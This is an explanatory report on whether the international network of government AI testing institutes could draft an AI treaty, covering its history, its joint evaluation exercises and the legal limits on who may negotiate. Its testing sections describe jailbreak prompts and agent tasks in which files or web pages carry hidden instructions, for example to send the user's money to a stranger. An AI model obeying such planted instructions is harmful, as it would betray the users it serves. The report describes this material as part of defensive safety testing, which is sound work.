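# Could the International Network of AI Safety Institutes Draft an AI Treaty?

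## What is the network, and what does drafting a treaty involve?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links government bodies that test advanced AI systems, or coordinate such testing, in nine countries and the European Union. It first met in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator. Several governments have since called for binding international rules on AI. For such rules, someone would have to define what counts as a dangerous capability and specify how to measure it. The network's members already do closely related work, which raises the question of whether the network could draft an AI treaty. The answer depends on what kind of body the network is and what "draft" covers.

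### How the network arose

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, defines AI safety institutes as publicly funded research institutions that focus on reducing the risks of the most advanced AI. They do research, test models (in some cases before release) and write guidance. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The British and American governments announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park. TIME reported a year later that both governments wanted the technical capacity to judge the newest models themselves. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI).

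The institutes are housed in different kinds of organisations. The American one belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Japanese one to an agency that promotes information technology, the South Korean one to an electronics research institute, and Singapore's to a centre at Nanyang Technological University. None of these hosts is a foreign ministry. When CSIS compared the members' stated functions in 2024, only the EU's AI Office had a regulator's job, which was to investigate breaches of the law.

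The plan to link the institutes came from the leaders of ten countries and the EU, who issued the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. They announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). They committed to very little beyond that, and their list of possible joint activities, from sharing information about models to building evaluations together, begins with "may include".

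The membership changed between the statement and the launch. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but have no seats of their own. They take part only through the EU (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). Kenya had not signed, but joined when the US secretaries of commerce and state announced the list that September. According to CSIS, neither Kenya nor Australia had by then said whether it would set up an institute, so a government could evidently join without one.

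The ten members met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, and China did not attend. The U.S. Department of Commerce, which hosted with the State Department, described the event as a "technical-level working meeting" on the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which developers build products), and risk assessment. The American institute became the network's first chair.

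At the launch the members adopted a mission statement. In it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety" and itself as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". The members set themselves four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common best practices for testing, which may include joint testing exercises;
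- shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results;
- inclusion, by which they mean sharing information and tools with countries at all levels of development.

The members qualify all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and add that they will act "in line with our mandates". They do not mention treaties. The closest they come is to hope that common technical understanding will support "the adoption of interoperable principles and best practices", which governments can adopt without a treaty.

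The network took its present name, which drops the word "safety", after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names. UK AISI issued a statement on the change on Monday 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), and the British government published a press release the next day. That release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, lists the same ten members and presents the new name as a "re-focus" on the science of measurement and evaluation. In 2026 the network, its membership unchanged, met again in Seoul, and according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) it completed its first guidance document at about the same time.

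### What the network has and lacks as an organisation

An international organisation such as the International Atomic Energy Agency is created by a treaty that states ratify. The treaty gives the organisation legal personality, which lets it hire staff, own property and sign agreements in its own name. The network has no founding treaty. Its founding texts are the Seoul statement and the mission statement, and neither contains the word "shall", which treaty drafters normally use to mark a duty. Neither text gives the network a legal existence separate from its members.

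Just before the launch, Adan and colleagues wrote that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who could join or for making decisions. They thought it was "better conceptualized as a gathering of various different entities" than as an entity. CSIS found no voting rule either. It wrote that leadership was horizontal by default, and that members acted by consensus or each opted in to what they liked. This suits a research forum, since a member that dislikes a project can stay out of it. Drafting a treaty this way is harder, because all the parties have to agree on the same text.

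The network had no secretariat, though several people wanted one. Adan and colleagues proposed a small office with permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and rotating places for others. *Safer together*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, weighs three models. A secretariat that rotates among the members spreads influence but loses institutional memory. A fixed one in a single country is steadier but invites suspicion of bias. An intergovernmental organisation such as the UN or the OECD could also host it, which would bring legitimacy and established diplomatic safeguards, but also slower procedures and perhaps less attention to the most advanced systems.

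All three of these publications date from the weeks around the San Francisco meeting, when the members had yet to discuss the network's structure, so they are weak evidence for how it runs today. The later announcements name a coordinator but mention no charter, secretariat or voting rule, though the members may have internal terms of reference. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post from February 2026, UK AISI said its task as coordinator for that year was to lead the effort to turn the members' discussions into detailed best-practice documents. The network therefore has somebody to organise the writing, but the coordinator is a member that has taken on extra work, whereas a treaty secretariat has staff who answer to all the parties.

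Who attends the network's meetings also suggests that its work is technical rather than diplomatic. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a photograph of the representatives at the Vancouver meeting, held before the network changed its name. They included Akiko Murakami of the Japanese institute, Oliver Ilott of UK AISI and Lucilla Sioli of the EU's AI Office. All three run technical bodies and do not conduct their governments' diplomacy.

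### How states make a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, under international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules for making treaties, lets states produce a text however they like. In practice, large treaties go through much the same stages, and the 1992 UN climate convention illustrates most of them.

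A treaty negotiation needs a mandate, which is a decision by some group of states to hold it. In December 1990, for example, the UN General Assembly set up a negotiating committee and instructed it to prepare a convention on climate change. A mandate settles the subject and who may take part, and often also the deadline and whether the result will be binding, so states fight hard over it.

The talks on autonomous weapons show how long states can argue over a treaty. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, speaking to Goldberg, traces the talks to a 2013 human-rights report and to discussions that began the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed that states start negotiating a set of rules, but failed to get agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N.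 talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding limits. The convention works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, according to the Associated Press text in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

As of late November 2026, no general treaty on AI safety is under formal negotiation, and no group of states has announced a mandate for one. The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. So far there is only a growing number of appeals. On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states "must explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Garekar's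 *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) uses the climate convention to explain the term, which means a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions for further action. In the same week more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, in favour of binding government oversight of the most advanced models. On 9 November the French president secured support from governments and seven companies for a joint text on independent assessments and incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions.

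In the UN's most recent step on AI governance, the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution in late November 2026 by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from the United States and the European Union. The draft's title, as given in the Russian report 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), refers to support for the UN's scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which hosts discussion. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December, but adopting it would not start treaty negotiations. The division still matters because 57 states voted against a resolution that would commit them to much less than a treaty would.

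Once negotiators have a mandate, someone must write a first draft. A state may submit a complete text, or the chair and the secretariat may assemble one from many proposals, with square brackets around disputed phrases. Shortly before the last session of the climate talks in 1992, the chair, the French diplomat Jean Ripert, circulated a compromise text that became the basis of the final deal. Whoever writes the first text has real influence, since the other parties then spend their effort on changing it.

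**Negotiation of obligations.** The parties bargain over who must do what, by when, and what happens if they do not. In 1992 the United States refused binding dates for emission limits, and the climate convention contains only a loosely worded aim. An AI treaty would raise similar disputes, such as whether a developer must stop training when a model reaches some measured level of ability, and whether foreign inspectors may check. Better tests can inform these decisions but cannot settle them. Adan and colleagues likewise regard the acceptable level of risk from AI as more a normative than an empirical question, "best left outside the scope of the Network".

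Treaties often put definitions, thresholds, methods of measurement and inspection procedures in annexes at the back. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in its main articles and lists the chemicals subject to special controls in an annex. Annexes usually bind the parties as fully as the articles do. States separate the two partly because different people write them, and partly because the technical material goes out of date sooner.

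**Adoption, signature and ratification.** Adoption fixes the wording but does not bind any state. Under the Vienna Convention, a conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote by default, although many negotiations require consensus. The delegates who adopt or sign a text generally need full powers, a document in which their state authorises them to represent it. By signing, a state normally signals that it means to join, and it must not undermine the treaty in the meantime. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound, and in many countries it requires a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it. The climate convention needed fifty ratifications and took effect in March 1994, a little over three years after the mandate, which is quick for a treaty of that size.

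An amendment to a treaty's main articles ordinarily binds only the states that accept it, so each one can require another round of ratifications. Many treaties have a simpler procedure for changing annexes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change recommended by the executive council takes effect for all parties unless one of them objects within 90 days. If one does, the full conference decides. In November 2019 the parties added the Novichok nerve agents to the controlled list as a technical change, which required no ratification. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure because AI models and the methods for testing them change quickly.

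### Three jobs that a "drafting body" can do

People who speak of a drafting body may mean any of three jobs in this process, and the jobs make very different demands.

A treaty's lead negotiator is usually a state, a group of states, or a chair the states elect. The negotiator proposes the obligations and brokers agreement on them, which requires political weight, the authority to make offers, and the trust of governments that disagree with one another. Whether technical institutes could ever have that authority depends mainly on their legal position in their own countries.

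A penholder, usually a treaty lawyer or a member of the secretariat, writes for the chair. After each round of talks, the penholder turns delegates' statements into articles, proposes wording to bridge gaps, and keeps the text consistent. Penholders don't openly decide anything, but their choice between "shall" and "should" can significantly change what a treaty requires, so the parties must trust them to be impartial. A ten-member network with no permanent staff of its own, and without China, would struggle to earn that trust.

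The third job is to write technical text at negotiators' request. They ask experts for a definition, a test procedure or a whole draft annex, and remain free to change or reject it. The writers need competence and a clear brief, but not the power to bind anyone. This job is the closest to how the network describes itself. CSIS saw an opportunity for it in 2024, when it remarked that diplomats without much technical expertise often staff international AI initiatives. Governments have begun to offer such expertise, though so far one institute at a time. At a remote meeting convened by the French president on 9 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed to mobilise the expertise of UK AISI, his government's institute.

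## What have the members tested and written together?

The members have published a handful of shared texts and three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes take part in the same evaluations and compare results. The exercises ran from October 2024 to July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise published by October 2026. In all three, the members cared more about method than about the models. They wanted to know what makes results differ between institutes or languages and whether they could agree on how to interpret them, which anyone writing a measurement into a treaty would also need to know.

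### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in the weeks before the San Francisco meeting so that the other members would have results to discuss. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on three benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, which show how often a model makes something up. MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) conceded that the first two were probably too easy for current models, but the members used them because they wanted to rehearse the process.

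On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their first scores differed by more than five percentage points, with Singapore at 89.9%. The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After the corrections, Singapore scored 96.2%, the American team 96.4% and the British team 94.8%.

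On SQuAD2.0, by contrast, the scores differed because the teams had deliberately written different prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. None of the teams had made a mistake, but they had put different amounts of effort into elicitation, the evaluators' term for bringing out a model's full ability. If a treaty imposed some duty on every model that scored above 80 on a test like this one, only the American result would trigger it.

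Debugging could not remove that difference, so the members reported the spread of scores together with the prompting methods. They noted that the right amount of effort depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers can leave that choice open, but treaty negotiators would have to agree on a method, or at least a minimum level of effort.

Only the American team ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had given it worked examples in English even when the question was in another language. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests. They also discussed registering experiment designs in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

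### The multilingual exercise

The members presented the second exercise in Paris in February 2025. Its larger part, led by Singapore and Japan, tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The members translated about 700 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, although for some languages they translated only part of the set. The prompts covered five kinds of harm: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

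Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in all ten languages. A third model graded the answers, and people at the member institutes then graded them again. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

On average, the human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15 points. The models did worst on jailbreaking, where at least one of them gave an acceptable answer only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

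The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate reached 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, they disagreed about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. For example, one prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automated grader accepted this answer because of the caution, while the human grader rejected it because the detail helped the user go ahead. In such cases the members reported the human verdict.

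Canada ran into a harder problem with Cantonese. Its team translated the prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One supposedly malicious prompt concerned the copyright of *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, fifty years after T. S. Eliot's death, so the prompt was no longer a valid test there. The Canadian team strongly advised the members to take local law into account next time. Whether the request was harmful depended on each country's law, so better translation would not have helped. A treaty limited to a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would have this problem much less often than one that also covered copyright or fraud.

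The British institute led a smaller part on cybersecurity. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in English and Korean, and on a benchmark of 13,000 prompts that France had developed for internal use. It made ten attempts at each item, for a total of 800 runs on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark. The members had learned from the pilot and agreed on the prompts and software beforehand, which shortened the review. In its summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) warned readers not to treat the results of either part as an indication that a system was unsafe or suitable for release.

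### The exercise on AI agents

The third exercise tested AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans a task and carries it out in several steps, using software tools such as a web browser or an email account. The members published the exercise in July 2025, when they met in Vancouver. Every member except the United States took part. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, describes it as the network's largest so far. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the details in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

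Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated so that no agent could do real damage. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but involved a file or web page with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group left out a detail or contained a trap, so that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person. An agent passed if it refused the harmful request, ignored the hidden instruction, or finished the innocent task safely.

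The larger of the two models passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one 23%. Both figures are well below those of the multilingual exercise, although the models and tasks were too different for a strict comparison. The scores measure competence as well as safety. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in a technical failure, which counted against the agent in some scenarios. In Farsi, incompetence may have raised scores instead. The smaller model did 8 points better on sensitive information in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team suspected that this was because it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

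Grading was also less reliable than before. Two automated graders disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of cases, most often because they were too lenient. People also disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent does harm when it sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some annotators forced a verdict on doubtful cases, while others marked them as impossible to assess. Even the finished report gives two English pass rates for the larger model, 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's. Seah and colleagues recommend that members agree on the ambiguous tasks before grading starts.

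South Korea and France also tried changes of their own. South Korea varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, with one exception it could not explain. France rewrote the automated grader's instructions because the original version required the grader to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew.

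The British institute led the cybersecurity part and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They tested two open-source models, called E and F in the report, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. All three institutes started from the same settings and changed one at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), led to almost no additional successes. Running more than five attempts per task reduced the uncertainty only a little.

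The members also found faults in the tests. In one Intercode task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Seah and colleagues warn that the scores may therefore understate what the models can do. If a treaty imposed duties once a model reached a measured level of ability, called a capability threshold, such faults could make a dangerous model appear harmless.

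The report also contains an error. In its statistical analysis, Model E did worse at higher temperatures and Model F was unaffected, but the key findings swap the two models. UK AISI repeated the error in its summary. The advice to tune such settings separately for each model still holds, but an annex that binds states would need more careful checking than this report received.

### Which members can run the tests

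The members share authorship of these reports, but their roles differed greatly. In their 2026 paper, Adan and colleagues used the public record of all three exercises to identify who led them and who ran the models. The table gives their totals, where "led" includes leading one part of an exercise.

| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
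| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The counts probably understate what the smaller participants did. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so other members may have had roles that went unrecorded. Money does not fully explain the pattern, since Canada is rich and has no recorded model runs. It may have preferred to specialise in translation and analysis.

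Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, it graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the grading guides. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was therefore well placed to notice grading errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the automated graders. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources does not list Kenya among those represented at the Vancouver meeting, where the members published the results.

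Adan and colleagues argue that more computing power alone would not close this gap, because whoever runs the tests also tends to set the categories of harm and the scoring. They want every participant to lead at least one part of an exercise and to have direct access to the models. This also matters for a treaty, because a government is less likely to trust a measurement that its own experts cannot repeat. At least two of the ten members have not yet shown publicly that they could repeat one.

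Many of the tools also belong to individual members. The British institute created Inspect, the software used for the cybersecurity tests, and HiBayES, a statistical method used in the third exercise. Singapore ran its tests on Moonshot. The third exercise used US CAISI's version of Cybench, although the United States did not take part.

The British institute can do considerably more alone than the network has done together. It has tested leading developers' models before their release, including for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The network has named only models that anyone can download in its exercises. A treaty on advanced AI would mainly concern the newest systems, which developers keep on their own servers. Access to those systems depends on arrangements between a developer and a particular government, and the network has no such arrangement of its own to offer negotiators.

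### The network's shared texts

The network's oldest technical text is a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, which the EU's AI Office coordinated with the UK for the San Francisco meeting. According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), it lists six aspects of a sound risk assessment: it should produce insights that people can act on, be transparent, be comprehensive, involve many kinds of stakeholder, proceed in repeated rounds, and be reproducible. Hardly any government would object to these, and two governments that accepted all six could still disagree about which risks to assess and how much risk to tolerate. In July 2025 the members added a research agenda, led by Australia and Canada, on managing the risks of AI-generated content.

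The members began to reach more specific agreement in San Diego in December 2025, when they and outside experts compared practices in automated evaluation. UK AISI published the resulting points of consensus and open questions in February 2026. NIST (2026), the American institute's parent body, called the consensus "preliminary" and said it reflected much of US CAISI's own work, including a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. That draft, NIST AI 800-2, describes voluntary practices for technical staff, and NIST accepted public comments on it until 31 March 2026. In its statement on the San Diego talks, NIST also promised that US CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. So at least one member already considers measurement practice worth negotiating over, although no obligations depend on it yet.

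The network's first best practice document followed in July 2026. It covers automated evaluations of language models, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines as repeatable tests that score each item without direct human judgement. NAAIMES (2026) chose the subject because new third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build, will probably start with tests of this kind. The members wrote the guidance to complement NIST AI 800-2. UK AISI describes four parts:

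- defining what an evaluation is for and choosing benchmarks that fit;
- making results comparable, both in how the model produces its answers and in how evaluators score them;
- improving elicitation in repeated rounds, so that the test measures the ability in question;
- running the test and tracking the results, with suitable logs and advice on common bugs.

These parts closely match the problems in the exercises. The second covers the kind of mismatch that made the first GSM8K scores differ. The third covers the uneven effort behind the SQuAD2.0 scores, and the fourth would help an evaluator catch a wrong file name. The members met these problems in practice and then wrote down how to deal with them, which is the best evidence that the exercises produced something lasting.

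Three members published companion papers under their own names on questions the February post had left open. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* covers testing a whole AI system in the place where people use it, rather than the model alone. It argues that a test has to suit the system's purpose and reflect how real users behave. That is sensible advice for a company about to install a chatbot, but it is harder to apply in a treaty, where parties would want one test that gives comparable results everywhere.

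*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED, sets out principles for reporting evaluation results. Canada favours as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method. It makes an exception for sensitive material, such as successful jailbreaks and test questions about chemical or biological weapons, because publishing it could help attackers or let the questions leak into future models' training data. Parties to a treaty would face a more serious version of this conflict. Each would want to inspect the tests behind a finding against it, but giving every party the questions would make the tests less useful.

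France's paper is for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. It recommends that they first identify the decision the test is meant to inform, who will make it and which results would change it. It then recommends starting with light tests and running deeper ones only if the light tests find something. This paper is the most useful of the three to negotiators, because a treaty would have to name the decision before anyone could design a test for it.

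The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. Guidance on agents will be harder to write than the July document, which is about tests that machines usually grade. In the exercise on agents, the automated graders disagreed with people in roughly a quarter of cases.

### How far this resembles treaty text

A treaty annex sets out what states, or bodies acting under their authority, must measure and how. The July 2026 guidance is voluntary and addressed to evaluators working for governments and businesses. According to UK AISI's outline, it covers how to measure an ability but sets no level at which anyone must report a model or stop training it. That makes it closer to a laboratory manual than to an annex. Negotiators would still find much of it useful. A threshold means little until the parties agree on the prompts, the limits on a model's output and the scoring rules, and the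 members know from experience how much each of these can change a result.

The pace was slow for a non-binding document. The institutes finished the guidance seven months after the San Diego meeting and twenty months after the network's first meeting. The climate negotiators took about seventeen months to go from a mandate to an adopted convention, with well over a hundred countries taking part. The comparison is a little unfair, because the UN had told the climate negotiators to finish in time for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, while the institutes were writing voluntary guidance. But it gives no reason to expect technical experts to draft quickly just because they are not diplomats.

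How the members handled disagreement matters more than how long they took. When two scores differed for a technical reason, they shared their logs and found the cause, which diplomats could not have done for them. They mostly left differences of judgement unresolved. They published the range of SQuAD2.0 scores, let France and South Korea try their own variations, and gave individual members open questions to write about. This worked well for research. Treaty drafters would have to pick one procedure for an annex, or decide who picks it when the parties disagree. The members have not yet had to do that when a government could lose a product launch or face an inspection because of a score.

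## Do the institutes have authority to negotiate for their governments?

The member institutes did not commit their governments to anything when they compared test scores or wrote guidance. A treaty commits governments, so the people who agree to its text need the authority to do so. International law determines whose agreement counts as a state's, and each state's own law determines which officials may give it. An institute official would face few obstacles under international law but many under domestic law.

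### Who may speak for a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules. Under Article 7, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can perform every act of treaty-making by virtue of their office. An ambassador may adopt the text of a treaty with the host country, and a state's accredited delegates to an international conference may adopt a text there. Anyone else ordinarily needs "full powers", a document authorising them to represent the state, unless the states concerned have shown that they don't require it.

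For treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General, the United Nations' *Procedural Information Letter from the Legal Counsel* (2025) asks that full powers include the title of the treaty, the full name and title of the person who will sign it, and the date and place. The head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister must sign the full powers. A science or industry minister therefore cannot issue them to the head of an institute, even one in that minister's own department.

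These rules apply to adopting a text, fixing its authentic wording and consenting to be bound. Article 7 does not require full powers to draft a treaty. Scientists from all ten members could write a complete AI treaty without breaking any rule of international law, but their text would have no more legal standing than one from a university. Article 8 covers officials who take steps beyond drafting without authority. If a scientist from US CAISI agreed at a network meeting that every government must report models above a certain score, the scientist's agreement would have no legal effect unless the United States confirmed it afterwards.

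Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all the states that draw up a text must consent to its adoption, except at an international conference, where a two-thirds vote is enough. The network has no vote in either case because it is neither a state nor an intergovernmental organisation. The EU is not a state either, but it can make treaties, and a companion convention of 1986 sets parallel rules for international organisations. Nine governments and the EU would therefore have to adopt any text from the network, each through a representative with the authority to act for it.

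### What an institute official would need at home

**The United States.** American officials follow the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 State Department circular. Under the U.S. State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), officials may not negotiate a treaty or other significant agreement without written authorisation from the secretary of state or an officer the secretary has chosen for this. The same rule covers "exploratory discussions" with another government, so an official from US CAISI could already break it by asking a British colleague, without authorisation, whether Britain might accept a binding threshold.

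To get permission to negotiate, officials send the secretary a memorandum, which the department's lawyers, its congressional office and other interested agencies must clear first. They attach a legal analysis and any draft of the agreement. Officials must separately request permission to sign. During the talks, they may not present anything beyond their instructions as an American position. If the result is a treaty in the American constitutional sense, two thirds of the senators present must also approve it.

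The Case-Zablocki Act extends the State Department's control to other agencies. Its implementing regulations, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), forbid any agency to conclude an international agreement without first consulting the secretary of state. The rule applies even if the agency signs in its own name or calls the document a technical arrangement. Whether a document counts as an international agreement depends on whether the parties intend to be legally bound, how significant the arrangement is and how precisely it describes their duties. Continuing scientific cooperation, including pooling data, can be significant enough. The State Department tries to finish a consultation within 30 days, and the agency may not start negotiating until the consultation is finished.

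US CAISI must also follow the rules of its parent department, the U.S. Department of Commerce. The department's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (1992) bars staff from starting a negotiation unless a senior official or the head of their operating unit authorises it. The department's general counsel then decides whether to take the matter to the State Department, and must receive the papers at least 60 days before signature.

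The Commerce order exempts discussions with foreign governments that are not negotiations, and it defines negotiations as structured discussions intended to lead to an international agreement. The network's talks on testing practice are therefore exempt. The order also exempts negotiations that another agency leads. US CAISI staff could therefore advise a State Department delegation on an AI treaty without going through the Commerce procedure, since the State Department would hold the authority to negotiate.

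Under the 2023 regulations, agencies must send the State Department even non-binding documents if they could significantly affect American foreign policy, and the department passes them to Congress. A technical document can qualify, but the network's July 2026 guidance probably does not, because the regulations mostly exempt the regular work of multilateral groups if it is published promptly.

**The United Kingdom.** British practice leaves more room for other departments. Under *UK Treaties*, the Foreign Office's guidance for the rest of government, the foreign secretary is responsible for concluding treaties even when another department leads the negotiation. Foreign Office lawyers must have the chance to comment on every draft. They advise on form and substance, but leave technical substance to the department with the expertise. They also arrange the full powers.

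The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes UK AISI, could therefore lead the British side of an AI negotiation, and UK AISI could supply much of the technical content. UK AISI's director would still be an unusual choice to sign the treaty. The Foreign Office minister Doug Henderson told Parliament in 1998 that ministers or ambassadors sign most treaties (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 February 1998 vol 306 c247W*).

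**The European Union.** Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2020) gives the main decisions to the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states. The European Commission recommends opening negotiations, and the Council decides whether to do so. The Council also names the negotiator and may issue directives that the negotiator must follow. It later authorises signature and concludes the agreement, usually by qualified majority. The European Parliament must consent to many kinds of agreement, including those with important consequences for the budget.

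The EU has already used this procedure for an AI treaty. In August 2022 the Commission asked for permission to negotiate the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation with 46 member states. The Council of the European Union granted it on 21 November in *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022). The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its staff could join a negotiating team, but they would work under instructions from 27 governments.

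The other members have their own controls. In Australia, for instance, the lead minister must ask the foreign minister for permission to negotiate, according to the Rule of Law Education Centre's *Steps to implement an International Treaty*. In all four systems, someone outside the institute decides whether negotiations may begin.

### Where the institutes sit in government

The table lists each institute's parent body, legal basis and main functions. The last column gives any stated role in international agreements or in representing the government abroad, and the two members with such a role are in bold.

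| Member | Institute and parent body | Legal basis | Main stated functions | Role in international agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision, 2025 | Testing, monitoring risks, advising ministers and regulators | None stated |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the industry department (ISED) | Government programme, 2024 | Research, testing methods, guidance | None stated |
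| EU | AI Office, in the European Commission | Commission decision, 2024, with powers under the EU's AI Act | Enforcing rules for general-purpose models, testing, codes of practice | **Supports work on international agreements** |
| France | INESIA, under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry | Government decision, 2025, with no legal entity of its own | Evaluation, research, risk analysis | None stated |
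| Japan | Japan AISI, in an agency of the economy ministry | Government decision, 2024 | Evaluation methods, guidance, coordination between ministries | None stated |
| Kenya | The ministry responsible for information technology; no institute when Kenya joined | None specific to an institute | Taking part in joint tests | None stated |
| Singapore | Singapore AISI, at Nanyang Technological University, under the digital ministry | Government designation, 2024 | Research, testing, guidance | None stated |
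| South Korea | Korean AISI, in a research institute under the science ministry | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Risk analysis, evaluation methods, international cooperation | None stated |
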